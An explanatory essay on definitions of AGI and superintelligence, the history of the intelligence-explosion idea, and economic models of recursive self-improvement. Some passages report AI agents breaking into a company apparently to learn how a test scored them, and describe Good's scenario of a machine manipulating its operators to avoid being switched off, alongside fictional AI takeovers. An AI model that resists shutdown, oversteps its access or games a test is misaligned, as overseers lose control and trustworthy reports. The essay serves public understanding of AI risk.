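# Standards for the transition from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence, and the risk of sudden escalation to superintelligence

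## What are narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people use their minds, such as recognising faces, translating text and proving theorems. Researchers commonly sort AI into three stages. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, including new ones. Superintelligence far exceeds people, or large groups of experts, in nearly every field. Some writers abbreviate narrow AI as ANI and superintelligence as ASI.

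AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is a clear example of narrow AI. It predicts the shapes of protein molecules better than any person can, and it does nothing else. There is no agreed example of general AI. The nearest candidates are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use the same underlying model to draft contracts, write software and solve mathematical problems. No superintelligence exists, but a hypothetical example is a system that makes more progress on a hard scientific problem than the whole research field working on it.

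The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning from the start. According to the history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that could stand in for people in almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. The book that took Legg's phrase as its title instead used it for systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown to their makers.

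### Why the borders are in dispute

People still use different tests to decide what counts as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The article *AGI Defined* makes the good objection that the internal combustion engine would have met this definition in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70 percent of the world's work. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on puzzles, instead asks whether a system can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

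The definition of AGI also has financial consequences. Under the 2023 terms of their partnership, OpenAI could withhold from Microsoft any model that reached AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests in how AGI was defined. According to press reports, they at one point considered defining it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

So informed people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that in his view AGI had already arrived, as Профиль's *OpenAI представила новые модели ИИ GPT-6.2 Astra и GPT-6.2 Sol* recalls. ARC Prize had just measured record scores for the model, but in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it declined to call the model AGI.

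### Four definitions

The Millennium Project, a futures organisation, defines AGI in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously, and that handles new and complex problems about as well as people do, or better. The report defines superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans. Such a system develops its own goals without human understanding or control, and its intelligence keeps growing beyond that of humanity as a whole.

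Loss of control is thus part of the definition of superintelligence. A machine that could outthink every expert on Earth but still obeyed its owners would not count as superintelligent. A governance project understandably wanted a name for the thing it feared, but this definition makes superintelligence awkward to measure, because a system's ability and whether anyone controls it are separate questions.

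In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", modelled on the levels of driving automation for cars. Its two axes, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), are performance (how a system compares with people on a given task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a set performance threshold). The rows below follow the restatements in *AGI Defined* and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The column headings follow *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

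| Level | Threshold | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no AI | none | calculator | – |
| 1, emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or slightly better | – | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2, competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | – | none by 2024 |
| 3, expert | 90th percentile | – | none by 2024 |
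| 4, virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none by 2024 |
| 5, superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold | none by 2024; this cell is superintelligence |

The grid improves on a yes-or-no question by giving each system a position, but it has two gaps. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that a general system must master, and called on other researchers to build a test that could grow over time. The grid also has only two levels of generality, narrow and general, although it has many levels of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

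*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. It takes ten abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score, and an AI must score 100 percent to qualify as AGI.

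GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust the total because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. They also admit that weights other than equal ones would be reasonable.

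The fourth definition focuses on superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "competent" on the Morris grid, although the grid sets a higher standard by comparing systems with skilled adults. A superintelligence must outperform large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, perhaps ten times faster. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify because each excels in only one domain.

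### One current model against all four

The leading models change places within weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 59 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI, which sells the model, reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

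The example here is GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the detailed testing covers its predecessor from September, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model probably does at least as well, but this is only a guess.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, ARC Prize measured 99.9 percent in one set-up, where the model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog, notes that the same tables that show the model's records place it last on Humanity's Last Exam, an exam-style test. It also notes that the model's perfect score on a test of breaking into software fell to 39 percent once the test excluded historical vulnerabilities. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6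 Astra」驚異の進化 "未知に挑む力"人間超える* gives the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software development, as 57.9 percent, which was still better than the two rivals in the comparison.

GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Millennium Project's definition of general AI only if "edit its code" is read loosely. The ARC-AGI-3 games are good evidence that the model can act on new problems without guidance, and in a set-up with more tools it even wrote its own planning software for each game. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. But helping to build the next model is not the same as rewriting itself. Astra is clearly not a superintelligence in the Millennium Project's sense, since OpenAI monitors and filters it and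 sells its use by the token.

On the Morris grid, the transition to general AI began in 2023, when ordinary chatbots were already in the "emerging" row of the general column. GPT-6.2 Astra probably belongs at least one row higher, but nobody can quite show this because most published scores compare models with one another rather than with skilled adults. ARC-AGI-3 did use human testers, but they were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle ability. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) similarly objects that those scores don't establish whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition, which concerns economic work.

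The model most likely fails the measure used by Hendrycks and colleagues, although this is an inference because they scored GPT-5 and not its successors. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would still score 90 percent. ARC Prize's results suggest that memory remains a weak spot. It ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that passes it information and keeps its work. In the standard harness, which any company's model can use, the model has to decide which notes to keep, and it scored 62.7 percent. It scored 99.9 percent in a harness with OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from what the surrounding software stores. This is limited evidence, because a game is short and Hendrycks and colleagues had days and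 weeks in mind.

The other weakness is recall. Artificial Analysis scores models from −100 to +100 on how accurately they recall information and how often they make things up. The best model in the Tom's Hardware report, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54.

Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. Their definition compares AI with the median human on most cognitive tasks, and someone else could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra meets it. They mention that AI has produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A machine might outdo a research field on a single problem like this, but their bar for superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, and a model that fails four in ten of the software tasks in a test does not outperform a corporation full of engineers.

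Depending on the definition, the same facts about the model mean that the transition to general intelligence began three years ago, that it is arguably complete, or that the model still lacks something as basic as memory. The model is not superintelligent under any of the four definitions.

### Uneven ability

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". A system can be superhuman in one field and poor in another, even a closely related one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how this appears in everyday use, when a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. High average accuracy is little help to users who can't tell which questions the model will get wrong.

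People's abilities are uneven too, but people tend to notice their weaknesses and compensate, as when a student works harder after a bad mark. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack much of this metacognition, the ability to watch and correct one's own thinking, and also have trouble updating what they know. Because the models' gaps differ from human ones, the usual assumption that someone good at one task is probably good at another does not hold for them.

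Engineering can hide a gap in a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength covers for a weakness. For instance, a model with a very large working memory can reread an entire body of code at every session, which looks like remembering it. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless want to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

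They also propose replacing the single score with a profile that shows, for each of ten mental faculties, what share of a representative sample of adults with secondary education the system outperforms. Good tests are still missing for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A profile would at least stop people from treating "human level" as a single threshold that a system crosses on one day.

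### Standards, laws, policies and safeguards

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for measuring, building or managing something. For example, the driving-automation levels that inspired Morris and colleagues let a carmaker and a buyer mean the same thing by "level 3". A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The Morris grid resembles a standard, but it is a research proposal and binds nobody.

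A law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or regulator can punish those who break it. A company writes its own policy and can change it. For example, under its policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI sorts models into risk levels such as "High" and "Critical", and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

A safeguard is a protective measure that lowers the chance of a failure or the harm it causes. In response to its ratings, OpenAI extended its monitoring of the model and tightened the filters that catch dangerous requests. Only a working filter stops those requests, though a standard may specify how to test it, a law may require it, and a company may promise it in a policy.

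### The two transitions

AI moves from narrow to general mainly by broadening from one task to most of the tasks that a person can do. To become superintelligent, it must then get much better across all of those tasks, a transition researchers call takeoff. Genewein and colleagues place the start of this transition at the ability of one median person and the end beyond that of tens of thousands of experts, and they describe four possible routes between them.

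The transitions to AGI and to superintelligence may overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that could do all of AI research and development without human input, and so produce markedly better systems. They say it could arrive before or after AGI. A system that was superhuman at AI research, but still had a poor memory or performed badly at other tasks, could therefore start the transition to superintelligence before the transition to AGI was complete.

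## Is sudden escalation to superintelligence only a science-fiction idea?

No, novelists and scientists developed the idea side by side for more than a century, and each group borrowed from the other. Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, published an early version in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and he described machines as if they were evolving too. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* repeats one of his examples, the small watch that had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler predicted that machines would come to rule over people, though over ages rather than suddenly, and he urged his readers to destroy every one of them.

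He reworked the letter into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned most machines. The narrator, a visitor, gets into trouble for owning a watch. According to Sci Phi Journal, he spends three chapters reporting what he reads in "The Book of the Machines", an old text that explains the ban.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951, that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in the novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing as saying that even if people could keep the machines in their place by turning off the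 power at the right moments, they should feel greatly humbled.

Around the same time, the mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar idea, apparently without drawing on Butler's novel. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes von Neumann's 1949 lectures on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann said that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while machines above that level can build ones more complex than themselves, and that this process can become explosive.

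### Good, HAL and the singularity

I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, gave the idea its modern form. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes machines that design better machines, and calls the result an "intelligence explosion". Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

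Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to his assistant, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 note that he suspected the machine would lead to human extinction.

In September 1965, while preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick wrote a memo asking for someone to advise on the computer scenes. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo. Good became one of the advisers. Paul Ceruzzi's article *2001: A Space Odyssey, HAL, and the Future of AI* (2018) credits him, rather than Kubrick or the screenwriter Arthur C. Clarke, with creating HAL, the ship's computer that kills its crew. History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* credits another adviser, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, with HAL's design and behaviour. In either case, a scientist helped to shape one of cinema's best-known AIs, in a film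 released three years after Good published the argument.

The other standard images came from thrillers. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, until one machine improves itself enough to take control of the planet. The film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel added Skynet, a military network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off.

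Vernor Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. By "singularity" he meant the point at which minds greater than human ones drive progress and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the effect first. In his account, they tried to work out where technology was going and could no longer see past a fairly near date, which made science fiction harder to write.

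### Which parts of the plot does the argument need?

In the film plot most people know, a single machine becomes conscious, turns on people, and takes over almost overnight. This plot combines a claim about speed (AI could become far more capable very quickly) with a claim about danger (people could lose control of it). Different things would have to be true for each claim to hold.

Neither claim depends on there being only one machine. Good wrote about a single first machine, but the intelligence explosion he described comes from machines doing the design work, which a thousand copies of a program could share. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and two of them, close links between people and computers and the biological improvement of the brain, don't involve a separate machine mind. A single machine matters mainly to a further claim, the subject of *Colossus*, that whoever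 builds superintelligence first will end up in charge of everyone else.

The claim about speed doesn't require machines to awaken either, although that idea doesn't come only from films. Vinge wrote about computers that are "awake" and networks that "wake up". Good's definition, however, mentions only intellectual performance, and in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he imagined machines without consciousness replacing humanity. He thought such a world would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it, but not impossible. The claim does require a threshold of ability, like von Neumann's critical level of complexity, above which machines can do the work of improving machines. A system could cross that threshold without anyone noticing, and Vinge imagined surprised researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

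Whether a machine is malicious has no bearing on how fast it improves. The claim that it would be dangerous doesn't require malice either, only that the machine pursues an aim people don't share and is hard to stop. Some fiction depicts this accurately. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. HAL is a borderline case. In The Conversation's account of the plot, HAL makes a mistake, refuses to admit it and blames human error, which looks more like a cover-up than hatred. In a real case from July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and the testing organisation METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test was scoring them.

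In the 1970 paper, Good also warned that switching off such a machine might be harder than it sounds. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest good pay for them, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could do all this without hating anyone, because being switched off would interfere with whatever it was doing.

Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the singularity, "or a day or two", and cited a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. The danger doesn't depend on a change that fast. If the change took two years and a parliament needed three to pass a law, the law would still come too late. But anyone who claims that escalation would be sudden must show that improvement would speed up well beyond the earlier trend. Otherwise, they are only forecasting progress.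 Neither Turing nor Good gave a calculation to show this. Turing said only that machines would not take long to surpass us, and Good said that they would leave human intelligence far behind, without saying how quickly.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison treats the danger as possible but too distant to work on yet, since Mars could become overcrowded one day but nobody has landed there. This was a reasonable view of AI in 2015, but it becomes less reasonable as AI becomes more capable. Even in 2015, one could reply that some precautions take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive.

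Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a more substantial objection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because evolution weeded out those without one. AI did not evolve this way, so it has no reason to want power unless someone builds in that desire.

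LeCun and Zador are right about the film version, and their argument is a good reason to drop malice from the scenario. It works less well against Good's version. A machine with no survival instinct may still resist being switched off if it has a task to finish, because it can't finish the task while it is off. Whether real systems behave like this depends on how developers train them, not on intelligence alone. The argument also doesn't address the claim about speed, since even a perfectly obedient AI could improve very quickly. Its owners would then have to decide what to do with it.

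The fact that an idea comes from science fiction does not show whether it is true. Novelists wrote about journeys to the Moon before anyone went there, and they also wrote about time travel. When Annalena Baerbock, the President of the UN General Assembly, opened a meeting on AI governance in 2025, she said in her *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* that what "recently seemed like science fiction" was now changing daily life. But her examples, such as detecting cancers and forecasting rain, are no evidence that the more extreme stories will also come true.

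Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would destroy humanity. McLauchlan (2025), reviewing the book in *Book of the Day*, points out that science fiction has given this warning for over a hundred years, but that its heroes usually win by confusing the computer with a paradox, teaching it to love, or blowing it up. Yudkowsky and Soares think such plots badly underestimate how inhuman and capable the machine would be, and if they are right, films have made people too calm about the danger.

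The record of missed dates is a better reason for doubt than the link with fiction. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, who knew that enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good was wrong, and Vinge's 2030 date has not yet passed. A missed date is stronger evidence that the forecaster misjudged the timing than that the proposed mechanism is wrong.

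### What vivid stories do to people's judgement

There is good evidence that detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it should. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates. But both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do.

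People can make the same mistake with the film plot about AI. Each added detail, such as the awakening or the malice, makes the story easier to imagine but can only lower the probability of the whole. Anyone whose belief in sudden escalation comes from *The Terminator* should therefore probably be less confident in it. This doesn't weaken the argument without those details, which has fewer parts that could be false.

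Little research directly examines the link between fiction and opinions about AI. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust military robots may enjoy films about them. The survey was also about weapons, not superintelligence.

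The other complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions about who gets a job. This would be a serious problem, and many critics of the AI companies believe that it suits those companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments don't fully answer the complaint, because they measured only what individuals said soon after reading, and a parliament with limited time for AI still has to choose what to discuss.

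### From Ng's joke to Wang's warning

Developers now talk about the subject quite differently. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long statement that began "Superintelligence is arriving", according to TheWrap. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. LeCun, who thought the fear was misplaced, had been Meta's best-known scientist.

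The occasion was an announcement two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several important computer checks and that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid.

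Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Meta, went further than Wang on the same day. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* quotes his post: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He took the word "Singularity" from Vinge's side of the tradition. A single proof, however great, doesn't meet any of the definitions of superintelligence in the previous section.

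Vinge believed that if the singularity could happen, it would, and that any law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Wang disagrees with him on this point, and called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a form of lazy thinking in the industry. In a follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of this, and that his own point was that people could still choose a different path.

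Warnings from people in Wang's position deserve some weight because they see models before the public does. But they also sell AI, and warning that it may soon surpass humanity makes their product look impressive. In the same follow-up, Wang praised Meta's record on safety, and Free Press Journal notes that he did not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

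Wang thinks AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only specialised know-how, practical set-up and experiments. He adds that AI research demands much less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models should soon be able to automate that research and improve themselves. The weak point in his argument is that it treats the remaining gaps as minor. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, but a new way of training a model may need weeks of expensive experiments before anyone knows whether it works.

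## How could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Wang's forecast of self-improving AI rests on essentially the same argument as Good's 1965 paper, which has four steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines design better ones still, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

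The first step is a prediction, the second is hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. Good's fourth step, that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, doesn't follow from the other three. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that ideas may become harder to find. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the successor builds one 5 percent more intelligent, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is ever more than 22 percent more intelligent than the first.

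The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument starts from a machine only as intelligent as a person. He argued that human-level AI will arrive, that AI above that level will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will come soon after that, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. He took superintelligence to be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

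Chalmers's argument that AI would go beyond the human level assumes that people will reach that level by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligence. Having children reliably produces human intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to produce a child twice as intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers have repeatedly got more capable models from larger training runs and better algorithms.

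Chalmers got from there to superintelligence by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds, each 10 percent gain leads to another 10 percent gain, so the gains never shrink as they did in the example above. Good's argument also depends mainly on this assumption. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could make the thesis false.

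Even if this is true, progress need not be sudden. If every generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last and takes just as long to build, the result is steady exponential growth, roughly like that of computer chips for decades. An explosion would require each generation to bring a larger gain or take less time to build than the last. Economists have a model of research that can be used to measure whether this would happen.

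### The growth equation

The model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Let S be the level of AI software, in the sense of how much useful thinking a given set of chips can do, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

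growth rate of S = k × Eᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b describes how much harder progress becomes once people have found the easy ideas. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29 percent, unless effort increases to compensate.

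As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, E is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for E makes the growth rate proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on whether a is larger than b, which researchers usually express as the ratio r = a/b, the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

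If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, then r is 1.2. When S doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Growth therefore speeds up by about 7 percent, and each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 0.933 months, 0.87 months, 0.81 months and so on. These times add up to about 15 months, so in the idealised model infinitely many doublings happen within that period.

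If a is instead 0.4 and b stays at 0.5, r is 0.8. The workforce then multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, which is not enough to offset the 0.71, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Physical limits end the first case long before infinity. A fixed set of chips can do only so many operations per second, and any piece of thinking takes some minimum number of operations, so there is only a finite amount of waste to remove. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels are 50 percent efficient today, they can become at most twice as efficient. As savings like this run out, b rises and r falls below 1. At the limit, r is zero because no amount of research helps.

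Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that it probably isn't just above the human level, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent species possible. The report also predicts that training the first AI that can take over AI research will use far more computation than a human brain does while growing up, which would leave room to make training more efficient. These arguments make a very low limit unlikely, but they don't show whether it is a hundred or a billion times higher.

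Whether r is above or below 1 also makes less difference in the first months than one might expect. If the first doubling takes one month, S would improve a thousandfold in about seven and a half months in the accelerating case above and in about 14 months in the fading case, and both would be extraordinarily fast by today's standards.

More extreme values of r make a bigger difference. Eth and Davidson also start from a doubling time of one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together with the first doubling, that is still a thirtyfold improvement in less than a year. With r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures ignore duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting a to 1. With a lower value of a, doubling times would change more gradually in both cases, so r alone determines whether growth accelerates, but how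 quickly it does so also depends on a.

### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all of AI research, but researchers can estimate r from past progress. This is because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, whether people or machines do the research.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson do this for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on problems with large amounts of data, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. This gives an r of 4, which they recommend taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

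Epoch AI had much better data for Stockfish, a free chess program. Whenever Stockfish's developers add an improvement, they estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but it does not rule out a true value above it.

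The chess data also show how unreliable the simple method can be. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's figures, dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish. This is about three times the careful estimate, and it implies that progress would be explosive rather than fade.

In other fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate over several years. It started with a vague guess about r and updated it using that single number. It measured effort by the number of people who had published relevant papers. The table gives the central estimates reported by Forethought and Epoch AI.

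| Field | Estimate of r | What the estimate covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Strength of play for a given amount of computation |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs for a common kind of planning problem |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computation needed to train an image recogniser |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Experience a system needs in order to learn a task |
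| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Efficiency of programs that solve logic puzzles |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Productivity, for comparison |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1, but none significantly. The estimate for computer vision, for example, has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The equation concerns the compute needed to run AI, since reducing it allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips, but the figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure the compute needed for training. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess and concludes that the data are consistent with an explosion through software alone, but are not strong evidence for one.

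*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of about 1.25 for software, taken from the same research. It allows for uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in the exponent b, so r could easily be on either side of the threshold.

The most important field, large language models, is not among these. Cunningham and colleagues collected newer estimates of how fast language models gain in efficiency, which range from 2.5-fold a year for the main phase of training at the largest scale to 10-fold a year for all methods together. Meanwhile, the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If total research effort tripled each year, the simple method gives an r between 0.8 and 2.1. More recent data have therefore not settled the question, and the same method was off by a factor of three for chess.

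### Forethought's forecasts

Eth and Davidson start with the estimate of r for computer vision and adjust it upwards. They think better training algorithms, together with improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, could double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

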